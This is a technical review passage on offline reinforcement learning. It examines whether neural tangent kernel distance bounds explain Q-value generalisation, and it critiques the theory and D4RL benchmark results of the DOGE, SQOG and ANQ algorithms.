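More recent theory also makes explicit the assumption that the function norm stays bounded. Lai, Chang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse regression with a fixed kernel instead of a network. Only some of their recorded trajectories include rewards. Their algorithm estimates the missing rewards cautiously, then works backwards from the last step. They assume that for any Q-function with values between 0 and H, the expected reward plus the best next value has a function norm of at most R_Q·H, for some constant R_Q. The target function in each round then has a bounded norm, whatever the previous round produced.

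This assumption is about the environment, and it can be checked in simple cases. Lai and colleagues show that it holds with R_Q = 2 if states lie in a unit cube and both the reward function and the transition densities have a norm of at most 1. Smooth random transitions average out the sharp changes that come from choosing the best action. Deterministic transitions don't average them out, so a jump in the value of the next state usually becomes a jump in the function to be learned, and no function with a jump has a finite norm under a continuous kernel. The assumption is therefore hard to defend for the many simulated control tasks that are deterministic.

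Lai and colleagues obtain a gap of order H√(d/N₁) + H^(5/2)√(d/N₂), up to logarithmic factors, for a kernel with d non-zero eigenvalues, where N₁ is the number of trajectories with rewards and N₂ is the number without. Extra trajectories without rewards reduce only the second term. The ReLU NTK has infinitely many non-zero eigenvalues, so it falls under their more general result, which replaces d with a measure of the kernel's complexity. Their coverage assumption is stricter than Nguyen-Tang and Arora's, because the data must cover every policy under consideration rather than only the optimal one.

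## Measurements inside trained reinforcement learning agents

Measurements inside a trained Q-network can separate the deviation, the error and the kernel, which a benchmark score can't do. The deviations measured so far are consistent with the bound, but also with much simpler theories. The kernel measurements suggest that training changes how updates spread between actions, which can't happen with a fixed kernel.

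### Errors in the random walk

Li and colleagues measured Q-value errors in their line-walking task. Each episode lasts 50 steps, the discount factor is 0.9, and arriving at position s′ earns a reward of (400 − (s′ − 10)²)/400. They generated datasets of 200 transitions that covered differently shaped regions of the plane of positions and moves. On each dataset they trained TD3 for 10,000 steps, then compared its Q-values with true values from simulated episodes.

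The raw errors were larger near the destination, where the true values are also larger. To remove this effect of scale, they plotted a relative error,

ε̂(s, a) = ε(s, a) − min_b ε(s, b),

where ε is the learned value minus the true value and b runs over all possible moves from position s. The relative error tended to be low inside the convex hull of the data and near its edges. The details of the maps changed with the random seed, but this pattern did not.

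The relative error shows whether the network overestimates some moves compared with others, the kind of error that misleads a policy. It doesn't measure accuracy. If the network overestimated every move from a position by 3, each move's relative error would be zero, even though no true value in this task exceeds 10. If it underestimated one move by 3 and got all the others right, the correctly estimated moves would each have a relative error of 3.

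The task also favours the argument for trusting values near the data. The reward changes by at most 0.1 per unit of position, so the true value changes slowly from one move to the next. A network that stays close to a correct output therefore can't be far wrong nearby. In a task where the true value drops steeply, the same deviations could come with large errors.

### Deviations in simulated robots

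In their second experiment, Li and colleagues measured deviations using the D4RL "medium" datasets for three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They trained three-layer Q-networks, with 256 units in each hidden layer, for a million updates with Adam.

They generated interpolated points as weighted averages of recorded state–action pairs, drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them non-negative and add up to 1. For extrapolated points, they made some weights negative and let the total differ from 1. For each generated point, they found the nearest recorded pair and computed the distance between the two and the difference in their Q-values. They don't report how many points they generated, beyond saying "lots".

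The largest deviation increased with distance, and its upper limit was lower for the interpolated points than for most of the extrapolated ones. Both results agree with the distance bound, but they are a weak test of it, because the largest deviation would also increase with distance for a linear function β·x, which has no hidden units.

The experiment doesn't test the square-root term, which matters mainly at short distances. For inputs of length 4, doubling the distance from 1 to 2 multiplies the bracket √(r d) + 2d by 1.71, and doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the bracket by 1.47. A Lipschitz bound would double in both cases. To distinguish the two bounds, an experiment would have to compare growth rates at many points very close to the data, but the square-root growth would still disappear at the very shortest distances, as it does in any finite ReLU network.

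The experiment also does not test the constant, because Li and colleagues drew an empirical upper limit around the measured deviations instead of predicting one from the function norm √(yᵀK⁻¹y). With a free constant, one can draw a curve of the right shape above any finite set of points at positive distances. The constant is hard to calculate because the kernel matrix for a million recorded steps has 10¹² entries.

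Input length could also explain the difference between interpolated and extrapolated points. Suppose each interpolated point is a weighted average of 100 independently chosen pairs, with all the Dirichlet parameters equal to 1. These averages have only about 14% of the spread of the recorded data. In HalfCheetah, after rescaling each state variable to mean zero and unit variance, the state part of a typical recorded input has length 4.1, while that of a typical average has length 0.6. Shorter inputs have a smaller r in the distance bound, so the bound allows less deviation for these points than for longer ones at the same distance from the data. Isolating the effect of the convex hull would require comparing points with similar lengths at the same distance from the data.

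### How far updates spread between inputs

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, measured the kernels of untrained Q-networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 units. They used 1,000 state–action pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks, with every action variable at one end of its range. For each pair, they averaged the absolute kernel values between it and the other pairs, then divided that average by the pair's kernel value with itself. A ratio near zero means that a training step on one pair barely changes the Q-values of the others.

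The ratio tended to rise with depth and had no clear relation to width. ReLU networks often had the highest ratios, and networks with sine activations had low ones. The infinite-width kernel also predicts a rise with depth over this range. A calculation done for this report gives ratios of 0.16, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.29 for ReLU networks with one to four hidden layers and no biases, using two perpendicular inputs of equal length.

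Achiam and colleagues checked how closely each TD3 update moved the Q-values in the direction of their labels, averaging over three random seeds. Networks with sine activations had better-aligned updates than networks with ReLUs, as the kernels measured before training had suggested. However, the sine networks generally earned less reward when run with settings that other researchers had tuned for ReLUs.

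Achiam and colleagues also prove a condition under which Q-learning with a fixed kernel converges. If all state-action pairs are equally common and the discount factor is 0.99, the condition requires the absolute off-diagonal kernel values in each row to add up to at most 0.5% of the diagonal value. For 1,000 perpendicular inputs and one hidden layer, the sum is about 159 times the diagonal value. Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and training may still converge when it isn't met.

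"Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning" also introduces PreQN, an algorithm that uses the kernel of each training batch to cancel the spread of updates within that batch. Without a delayed target network, PreQN was stable with sine activations but occasionally diverged with ReLUs. Lowering the learning rate fixed this but reduced performance somewhat. PreQN doesn't correct the spread to inputs outside the batch, which usually include the next state–action pairs used to compute the labels.

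Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the neural tangent kernel varies across actions in trained networks. They trained the networks with IQL, an algorithm that learns values only from recorded actions, on "expert" data with nearly optimal actions and on "medium" data with more varied ones. In each network, they fixed a state, computed the kernel between a reference action and every other action, and divided the result by the reference action's kernel value with itself. For Hopper and a double pendulum, this ratio was high for all actions after training on expert data, but after training on medium data it was high near the reference action and fell with distance.

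The networks trained on expert data also assigned almost the same value to every action. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues trained a network directly on the true values of a simulated car task. The car receives a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 30a² for an action a between −1 and 1. When the recorded actions were all within 0.05 of the optimal one, the learned values were flat across the whole range of actions, so moving labels cannot be the only cause of the flatness. The network estimated the true values well when the recorded actions were within 0.5 of the optimal one.

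A flat Q-function gives every action in a state the same value, so it satisfies the distance bound there at any distance. Its error can still be large, because the true value falls as actions get worse. Kim and colleagues also trained policies to choose the actions with the highest learned values. These policies had normalised scores between −4.1 and 1.8 on expert data for three robots, and between 52.8 and 92.1 on datasets of mixed quality. The expert data contained better actions but too little variety for the network to learn which actions were bad.

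The ratio can be high across all actions even before training. Hopper has 11 state variables and 3 action variables. For a state of length √11, the two-layer kernel at infinite width, without biases, gives a ratio of 0.93 between the zero action and (1, 1, 1), the furthest corner of the action space. The state makes up most of the input, so changing the action changes the input vector's direction only slightly. Training on expert data may therefore have left the kernel almost as flat as before training, while training on medium data made it more selective.

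Ma, Tang and colleagues try to reduce this spread in *Reining Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Representation Distinction* (NeurIPS 2023). Like Yue and colleagues, they describe how the values of unrecorded state-action pairs feed back into the labels. Their method adds a penalty on the kernel between the recorded action and the action the policy would take in the same state. If the policy starts to resemble the recorded behaviour, this penalty can suppress too much useful generalisation. A second stage therefore penalises the kernel between the policy's action and a deliberately chosen out-of-distribution action instead.

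The penalty loosens the distance bound. The squared feature distance between two inputs is K(x, x) + K(x′, x′) − 2K(x, x′). If both inputs have a kernel value of 2 with themselves, lowering the kernel between them from 1.9 to 1 raises their feature distance from 0.45 to 1.41, which roughly triples the permitted deviation for a given function norm. The same change weakens the feedback from a value to its own label, which makes training more stable. A high kernel between nearby inputs therefore helps keep their values close, but it can also make those values diverge together.

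The penalty also can work only if the kernel changes during training. In the NTK regime the kernel stays fixed, so the penalty would have no effect.

### Does the kernel stay fixed?

A fixed kernel does not depend on the labels or the dataset. Kim and colleagues found different kernels after training on expert and medium data, which is evidence that training changed at least one of them. They examined only a few networks and reference points, so their results don't show how much the kernel changes on average.

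The usual training settings also make a large change likely. With Adam, a million updates at a learning rate of 0.0003 could move a weight by 300 if they all had the same sign, or by about 0.3 if the signs were random. Weights in a layer with 256 units typically start with a magnitude of about 0.06 or less. These estimates are rough, but they are much larger than the tiny movements the NTK regime requires.

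In *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness*, Surdej, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained agents using networks whose activation functions are ratios of two polynomials with adjustable coefficients. Every 10,000 environment steps during training, they computed the kernel matrix for 256 state–action pairs. On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, larger initial coefficients produced matrices of higher rank, and only networks with large initial coefficients solved the tasks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control tasks, the rank stayed high regardless of the initial coefficients.

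Rank matters because the function norm formula needs an invertible kernel matrix, and the norm can become very large when the matrix is close to losing rank. But rank does not measure how far the kernel has moved, since two full-rank kernels can spread updates in completely different ways. The results also do not show whether high rank made the MetaWorld agents succeed or merely accompanied some other benefit of the large coefficients.

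Loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn new labels, is stronger evidence against a fixed kernel. With a fixed kernel, the error always decays at the same rates, so even after long training a network should learn new labels for the same inputs as quickly as before. Surdej and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled the labels of handwritten digits over 60 tasks and found that their networks gradually lost the ability to adapt. The inputs came from the same dataset throughout, so changing inputs can't easily explain the decline. The experiment used supervised training, but Q-learning also repeatedly replaces the labels.

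*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) connects plasticity to the condition number of the kernel matrix, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. When this number is high, the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate so much that training makes little progress in the directions with small eigenvalues. In the earlier example of two unit-length inputs 0.01 radians apart, the condition number is about 1,200. Training with a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue then takes about 840 steps to halve the error in the difference between the two outputs. The paper describes feature learning as a shift of the kernel towards the directions a task needs, which can leave the network poorly prepared for the next task.

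Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, argue that reinforcement learning can lower the rank of a network's kernel matrix. In a sufficiently large network, random initial weights give a kernel matrix of full rank with probability one. This guarantee no longer applies in reinforcement learning, because each round starts from the weights left by the previous round. Their argument doesn't show how often the rank falls. In their experiments, they tracked plasticity with a measure based on the size of the gradients rather than on the kernel.

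Their second explanation is that new data have less and less influence. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the stored data, so its contribution to the gradient at the start of a round also shrinks like 1/k. The change in the labels also contributes to that gradient. Wu and colleagues remove this contribution by setting all values after the end of an episode to zero, but this works only for the last step, since labels for earlier steps still depend on changing values. In offline reinforcement learning no new episodes arrive, so only the change in the labels contributes.

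St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, analyze a more realistic training procedure, in which the training batch can change and the target network stays frozen for a while before each update. They prove that the kernel of an infinitely wide network still stays constant over a finite training time, and they derive a formula for the resulting values. The order of the batches affects the final values. Their experiment, on a small deterministic grid, uses this formula in place of a network, so it doesn't test whether the kernel of a finite Q-network stays fixed.

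Yue and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for a stable kernel. On their D4RL tasks, they found that the kernel's shape settled late in training, though its overall scale could still grow. Even if this holds more widely, it supports only the version of the bound that starts partway through training, not one that uses the initial kernel.

### Which distance?

All these comparisons also depend on how one measures distance. A Q-network's input may combine positions, speeds, joint angles and motor commands, and Euclidean distance adds their squared differences as if they had the same units. Suppose a new input has position 0 and action 0, one recorded pair has position 0.5 metres and action 0, and another has position 0 and action 0.6. The first pair is nearer if position is in metres, but the second is nearer if position is in centimetres, because the first is then 50 units away.

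The distance bound remains valid after such a change, but it then applies to a different trained network. Suppose a two-layer network without biases is trained on a single pair with position 1, action 0 and label 1. At the same position with action 1, its output at infinite width is 0.909. Measuring position in units one tenth as large changes the two inputs to (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the output to 0.984. The nearest-point distance is 1 in both cases, but the output's deviation from the training label is about six times smaller in the second.

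Li and colleagues rescale each state variable to mean zero and unit variance in the robot locomotion tasks but not in the maze tasks, so distances from the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. Rescaling removes the dependence on physical units, but it gives every state variable equal weight, so a sensor reading with no effect on the value contributes as much to the distance as one that determines whether the robot falls.

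The DOGE algorithm learns a function that estimates the average distance from an action to the actions recorded in the same state, instead of using the nearest-point distance. If a state has two equally common recorded actions, −1 and +1, this average is 1 at both of them and at the unrecorded action 0. The nearest-point distance would be 0 at the recorded actions and 1 at the unrecorded one. Limiting the average distance therefore can't keep a policy close to individual records when the recorded actions form separate groups.

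Another option is the exact feature distance, computed from the network's parameter gradients. It reflects how strongly the network responds to each input variable, including the effect of any rescaling before training. It still requires a bound on the function norm, and it changes whenever the kernel changes.

The table compares the theory's assumptions with common practice, including the settings that Li and colleagues and Surdej and colleagues use.

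| | Assumption | Common practice | Is the effect on the distance bound known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Infinite | 256 units per hidden layer | Partly. There is an extra gap, with no useful limit on its size for ordinary ReLU Q-networks. |
| Depth | One hidden layer | Two or more | Yes, for a fixed kernel. The square root remains, with a larger multiplier. |
| Kernel | Fixed | Changes during training | Not in general. If the kernel settles, a bound can start from that point. |
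| Optimiser | Gradient descent | Adam | Partly. The coefficient vector can be longer than the function norm formula allows. |
| Step size | Infinitesimal | Learning rates of about 0.0003 to 0.001 with Adam | Yes for gradient descent with a fixed kernel and small enough steps, but not for Adam. |
| Batches | All data at once | 256 transitions | Partly. At infinite width there is a formula for the outputs, which depend on the order of the batches. |
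| Training to convergence | Fits every label | A set number of updates | Yes for gradient flow with a fixed kernel. Stopping early limits the norm but leaves errors at recorded pairs. |
| Targets | Fixed labels | A target network that moves 0.5% of the way at each update | Yes for one round of fitting. Over many rounds the function norm can grow without limit. |
| Layer normalisation | None | Present in some networks | Yes at infinite width. It bounds the deviation far from the data and leaves the square root near it. |
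| Distance | Euclidean, in the network's input units | Raw or rescaled inputs, depending on the task | Yes. Rescaling all inputs equally has no effect without biases, but rescaling one variable changes the kernel, the norm and sometimes the nearest point. |

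## Benchmark results of algorithms built on the distance bound

Three algorithms for offline reinforcement learning use the distance bound to justify giving values to actions outside the dataset. Li and colleagues derived DOGE from the bound. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) introduced SQOG, and *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ANQ. All three score well on the D4RL datasets, but none calculates the bound, and simpler theories would explain the scores equally well.

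A D4RL score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table adds up published scores for 12 locomotion datasets (three simulated robots, each with four levels of data quality) and for six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze. The figures for TD3+BC, IQL and CQL come from the DOGE paper.

| Algorithm | Treatment of unrecorded actions | Locomotion | AntMaze |
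|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | Penalises the policy's squared distance from recorded actions | 698.5 | 145.9 |
| IQL | Does not evaluate them | 717.4 | 389.0 |
| CQL | Lowers their values | 735.1 | 297.7 |
| DOGE | Limits the policy's average distance from recorded actions | 768.6 | 403.3 |
| SQOG | Pulls their values towards those of nearby recorded actions | 848.0 | – |
| ANQ | Uses them in labels if they are near recorded actions | 875.4 | 441.6 |
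| SVR | Allows those the data-collecting policy could have taken | 883.3 | – |

SVR, which has no distance rule, scores slightly higher on locomotion than the three algorithms that cite the bound. Small gaps between totals mean little, as the figures for CQL show. Li and colleagues report a locomotion total of 726.1 for CQL, but their 12 CQL scores add up to 735.1. The CQL scores that Yao and colleagues and Mao and colleagues use for the same datasets add up to 708.9. On AntMaze, CQL's published total is 297.7 in one paper and 218.0 in another.

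### DOGE limits the distance to the centre of the data

Li and colleagues train a network g(s, a) to estimate distances. They take a recorded state, draw a random action, and use the distance between the random action and the recorded one as the label. The best-fitting g gives the average distance from an action to the actions recorded in that state. The policy then maximises the Q-value, as in TD3, but the average of g over its chosen actions must not exceed a threshold G. By default, G is the average of g over the recorded state-action pairs.

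Li and colleagues prove that g is at least the distance from the action to the mean recorded action, so keeping g below G keeps the action within G of that mean. The theorem that motivates DOGE instead uses the distance to the nearest recorded pair, and either distance can be small while the other is large.

Suppose the recorded actions in some state are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Then g(a) is (1 + a²)/2 and G is 2/3. If the limit is applied to this state alone, it allows only actions between −0.58 and 0.58. It therefore excludes 42% of the recorded actions, even though their nearest-point distance is zero. In the earlier example, with half the recorded actions at −1 and half at +1, G is 1, so the limit also allows all the unrecorded actions in between.

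A dataset with continuous states rarely contains the same state twice, so a network that fit the data exactly would make g zero at every recorded state-action pair. G would then also be zero, and the policy would have to copy the data. DOGE leaves room for new actions only because the network for g smooths over similar states. The size of this network mattered little in tests by Li and colleagues. On the Hopper "medium" dataset, three sizes gave scores between 98.6 and 101.4.

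DOGE is also closer to TD3+BC than its motivation suggests. For a given state, TD3+BC penalises an average squared distance that equals the squared distance to the mean recorded action plus a constant. Both algorithms therefore pull the policy towards the middle of the recorded actions. DOGE's pull grows more slowly with distance, and a multiplier between 1 and 100 adjusts its strength during training. Because the multiplier never falls below 1, the pull remains even when the policy is well within the limit.

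DOGE's lead of 33.5 points over CQL on locomotion comes from a single dataset, Hopper "medium", where DOGE scored 98.6 and CQL scored 58.5. CQL leads by 6.6 points in total on the other 11 datasets. On AntMaze, DOGE leads IQL by 14.3 points over five random seeds. If the seeds are independent, that lead is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also replaced the default threshold with different quantiles of g over the recorded pairs.

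| Quantile used for G | Locomotion total |
|---|---|
| 30% | 516.2 |
| 50% (default) | 768.6 |
| 70% | 747.9 |
| 90% | 715.5 |
| 100% | 605.7 |

With the 30% quantile, the multiplier kept growing on some tasks, which happens when the policy can't meet the limit. The 100% quantile hardly limits the policy, but the total score is still fairly high, perhaps because the policy is still pulled towards the data. Results also became less stable: the Hopper "medium" score was 32.9, with a standard deviation of 54.3 across seeds.

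### Mazes with missing data

Li and colleagues also tested DOGE on AntMaze data with gaps. In the medium and large mazes, they removed the data from two strips on the route to the goal, each 2 units wide and 9 or 10.5 units long. The strips contained about a tenth of the data. The totals below cover four datasets.

| Algorithm | Full data | Two strips removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE | 242.8 | 110.4 | 55% |
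| IQL | 234.1 | 24.0 | 90% |
| CQL | 169.6 | 19.2 | 89% |

DOGE kept far more of its performance than the other two but still lost more than half. Its results varied widely between seeds, with a score of 40.2 and a standard deviation of 32.9 on one medium maze. With only one strip removed, its total was 142.3.

This is DOGE's most impressive result, but the distance rule may not be the cause. The rule limits the distance between actions, and training applies it only at recorded states. Here the data contain no states inside the strips, so once the robot enters one, its behaviour depends on how the policy network generalizes from other positions. The middle of a strip is also about 5 units from either end, so the distance bound allows large deviations there. Euclidean distance also ignores walls, so two positions on opposite sides of a wall can be close but have very different true values.

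Showing that the distance rule matters would require replacing it with another penalty while keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. TD3+BC comes closest to this, but it scored zero on these mazes even with all the data, so removing data could not lower its score.

### SQOG makes values flatter around recorded actions

SQOG adds one term to the training loss of TD3+BC's Q-networks. For each recorded state-action pair, it adds random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to the action and trains the value at the noisy action towards the value at the recorded action. The policy keeps the same kind of penalty as in TD3+BC.

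The accompanying theory covers the convex hull of the data and all points within a distance R of it, where R is the largest distance from any point in the hull to its nearest data point. Yao and colleagues restate the distance bound for this region and conclude that the deviation there is at most a constant. The same is true of any bounded region, so the result doesn't show that this one is especially safe. Their other safety guarantee, uniform continuity, also holds for a continuous network on any closed and bounded region.

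In the restatement, Yao and colleagues wrongly assume that every point in the neighbourhood is within R of the data, but their definition only places it within R of the hull. For example, if the data are the points (0, 0) and (2, 0), R is 1, and the point (1, 1) is in the neighbourhood but 1.41 away from the data. The distance to the nearest data point can't exceed 2R, so correcting the error changes only the constant.

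Their Theorem 1 uses the NTK regime to compare two versions of a label. One is the true expected value of r + γQ(x′), and the other uses the recorded rewards and next states. If the learned policy is close to the data-collecting policy, the theorem limits the difference between them to

c/√N + (γc′/√N) · C · max(√(ℓd) + 2d).

Here c, c′ and C are constants, d measures how far the policy's actions are from the recorded ones, and ℓ depends on the length of the inputs. Yao and colleagues call N the size of the dataset, but averaging reduces the noise in a label only if the dataset contains the same pair more than once, which is rare with continuous inputs.

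The theorem doesn't limit overestimation, although Yao and colleagues describe its second term as a bound on that error. In a deterministic environment, both versions use the same reward and next state, so the difference between them is zero whatever value the network gives to x′. The theorem would still hold in the earlier example of a transition with x′ = 1.1x, where the network's value at x′ reached 865 when the true value was 0. It therefore cannot support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that values at recorded pairs are nearly accurate.

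The theorem's limit on d also can't hold in every unit of measurement, because d is a distance and the limit is proportional to the squared lengths of the largest and smallest actions. Expressing actions in a unit ten times as large divides d by 10 but divides the limit by 100.

Yao and colleagues also argue that the value at a recorded action is a good label for nearby actions. They show that the network's output changes little over a short distance and conclude that the true value does too. This doesn't follow, because a small change in action can make a robot fall over and sharply lower the true value, even if the Q-network is smooth.

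In practice, the added loss term smooths the network, which doesn't need to be smooth already. For small noise with variance σ² in each action variable, the term is approximately σ² times the squared slope of the Q-function with respect to the action. A network with a tight distance bound would already have similar values at the recorded and noisy actions, so the term would be small. SQOG's success therefore doesn't require its networks to be in the NTK regime.

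Yao and colleagues tested the error directly in a small experiment. They trained TD3+BC and SQOG on a million samples from a double pendulum with a single action variable. For the two most common states, they compared the learned values across the whole action range with true values from simulation. SQOG's values were usually close to the true ones, including at rare actions just outside the hull, while TD3+BC's were often wrong. The experiment is better evidence than a benchmark score, but it covers only two states.

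SQOG's average score on the 12 locomotion datasets was 70.7, compared with 58.2 for TD3+BC and 64.1 for DOGE. It scored higher than DOGE on nine of the 12. The comparison with TD3+BC is the most informative because the two algorithms are so similar, but it isn't fully controlled, since Yao and colleagues took the TD3+BC scores from an earlier paper. They also used DOGE's published scores.

A weight of 0.5 on the smoothing term generally worked best in tests on three datasets. Larger weights made it harder to learn accurate values for recorded actions, and smaller ones left the values of new actions poorly trained. Normally distributed noise worked better than uniform noise over the same range.

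### ANQ searches around each recorded action

ANQ searches for a better action near each recorded one. An auxiliary network outputs a shift δ, and a second network, V, learns approximately the highest value among the shifted actions in each state. The Q-network is trained on the labels r + γV(s′). The final policy imitates the shifted actions and gives more weight to those with high values.

The search radius is meant to be ε · exp(−αA), where A is the advantage of the recorded action (its Q-value minus the value of the state). With α = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a radius of 0.37ε, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 2.72ε. Mao and colleagues argue that expert data is usually concentrated and needs tight limits, while poor actions leave more room for improvement. The distance bound doesn't support this rule, because its constant is the same for every recorded pair, so a larger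 radius around a poor action allows a larger deviation.

Mao and colleagues' Lemma 2 applies the distance bound to two actions in the same state, and they call it a direct corollary of the theorem by Li and colleagues. The lemma assumes an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network and an infinitesimal learning rate, whereas ANQ's networks have two hidden layers of 256 units and train with Adam. It also keeps the unspecified constant from the original theorem.

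The practical algorithm replaces the radius with a penalty. The auxiliary network maximises

Q(s, a + δ) − λw‖δ‖,

where w is exp(αA), clipped to a fixed range, and λ is 0.1 or 5 in the benchmarks. A shift is worthwhile only if it raises the Q-value by at least λw per unit of distance. ANQ therefore selects the actions where the network's values rise fastest, which are also the ones where an overestimate would do most harm.

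Under the NTK assumptions, the distance bound turns this penalty into a radius. Let C be the function norm and r the smaller length of the two inputs. A worthwhile shift satisfies λw‖δ‖ ≤ C(√(r‖δ‖) + 2‖δ‖), and therefore

‖δ‖ ≤ C²r/(λw − 2C)² if λw > 2C.

If λw is smaller than 2C, the bound gives no radius. The shift is then limited only by the network's output range, which is wide enough to move an action from one end of the action range to the other. The function norm can grow during Q-learning, so a penalty that keeps shifts short early in training may not keep them short later.

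Mao and colleagues also prove that neighbourhoods of recorded actions can cover everything the data-collecting policy might do in a state. Their theorem requires a number of records that grows quickly with the number of action variables. For HalfCheetah, which has six, halving the neighbourhoods' radius requires at least 64 times as many records of the same state. Most states in these datasets occur only once, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

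ANQ scored 1,194.5 in total on 15 locomotion datasets, including three with expert data. SPOT, the best of the nine other methods in the main comparison, scored 1,139.9. In a further comparison, SVR scored 1,200.5. On AntMaze, ANQ had the highest total, 441.6, compared with 430.2 for STR, which also keeps to actions the data-collecting policy could have taken. Neither comparison includes DOGE or SQOG.

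In the noisy-data test, Mao and colleagues mixed random and expert data in different proportions. ANQ generally scored higher than CQL, IQL and SPOT, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell. Adapting the radius to the advantage worked better than using a fixed radius. In the limited-data test, they randomly discarded transitions from the AntMaze datasets. With λ set to 2, ANQ scored higher than IQL and SPOT at nearly every level of removal.

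Mao and colleagues tuned SPOT for the noisy and reduced datasets and CQL for the noisy ones. They ran IQL with the settings recommended in the IQL paper, so some of ANQ's lead over IQL may come from tuning.

As Mao and colleagues lowered λ, which increases the radius of allowed shifts, the learned values rose and, for some seeds, diverged. Scores improved at first and then fell. Making the radius depend on the advantage also helped up to a point, but a very strong dependence (α = 20) could reduce scores.

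### Random shifts and optimised shifts

Mao and colleagues also compared different ways of choosing the shift on the 12 locomotion datasets.

| Shift | Locomotion total |
|---|---|
| None (IQL) | 718.8 |
| Random noise | 656.7 |
| Optimised by the auxiliary network | 875.4 |

This comparison shows most clearly how little the distance bound explains. For shifts of a given length, the bound permits the same deviation whether the shift is random or optimised. The 219-point gap arises because optimised shifts follow the direction in which the learned values rise, and that direction apparently often leads to better actions. The bound limits how much the values change near the data, but it doesn't ensure that they rise towards better actions.

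The comparison has weaknesses. The random noise never exceeded 0.5 in any action variable, while the optimised shifts could be larger. The IQL scores and their standard deviations also match those in the SQOG paper, so they probably come from earlier work rather than a new run of ANQ with the shift removed. ANQ differs from IQL in other ways, such as having four Q-networks and building on TD3.

SQOG and ANQ use the same theorem in opposite ways. SQOG trains the Q-function to be flat around recorded actions, while ANQ relies on it having a useful slope there. Mao and colleagues argue explicitly that their method doesn't need smoothing. Both approaches raise scores, and the distance bound is compatible with both, so the success of either is not specific evidence for the bound.

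### Simpler explanations for the scores

The benchmark results would look much the same if the networks and the true values were merely Lipschitz in the action. Small moves away from the data would then be safe and large ones risky, even without a fixed kernel. Each algorithm has at least one setting that worked best at a moderate value, as this explanation would predict.

In another result, Mao and colleagues assume that the probabilities of the next states are Lipschitz in the action, meaning they change by at most k times the change in the action. They then prove that keeping actions within ε of recorded ones changes the distribution of visited states by at most γkε/(2(1 − γ)), which is 49.5kε for γ = 0.99. The distance between two distributions can't exceed 1 on this measure, so the bound is informative only if kε is below about 0.02. The assumption also excludes deterministic simulators,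 because two actions that lead to different next states in such a simulator have no outcomes in common, however similar the actions are, so no finite k exists.

The main results for SQOG and the tables for ANQ leave out the nearest-neighbour method that Ran and colleagues presented at ICML 2023, which would make a useful comparison. Mao and colleagues cite it among the works that assume Lipschitz transitions. Its use of nearest neighbours is closer to the theorem's distance than DOGE's average is. Testing both methods with the same base algorithm and the same typical distance from the data could show whether the nearest-point distance matters.

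Mao and colleagues group Ran's method with TD3+BC and Doubly Mild Generalization, which they published with Yuhang Jiang at NeurIPS 2024. All three use a penalty that draws the policy towards recorded actions. Mao and colleagues point out that such a penalty can't guarantee that the policy stays near the data. When the recorded actions form separate clusters, a policy that outputs a single action may choose an action between them. Mao and colleagues describe Doubly Mild Generalization as exploiting mild generalisation beyond the dataset, which doesn't in itself require a fixed kernel.

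Caution alone is another possible explanation. Even TD3+BC, which simply penalises distance from recorded actions, does well on many of the locomotion datasets. Mao and colleagues argue that methods of this kind are too restrictive. They prove that such a policy can improve on the data-collecting policy by at most 2R_max√ε/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward and ε measures how different the two policies may be. For γ = 0.99, the limit is 20,000R_max√ε. No policy can be worth more than 100R_max, so this limit adds a restriction only if ε is below 0.000025. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether caution reduces performance much in practice.

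A better test would use a prediction specific to the distance bound. Close to the data, where the square root dominates, the distance permitted for a given deviation is proportional to 1/(C²r), so doubling the function norm C should cut that distance to a quarter. Under a Lipschitz rule, doubling the constant would only halve it, and plain caution implies no particular relationship. One could estimate the function norm on samples of the data, set the radius accordingly, and compare the result with a fixed radius of the same average size. Varying the width of the Q-networks would also help, because NTK theory should become more accurate as they get wider. Li and colleagues varied only the network for g, and Mao and colleagues kept their Q-networks at one size.
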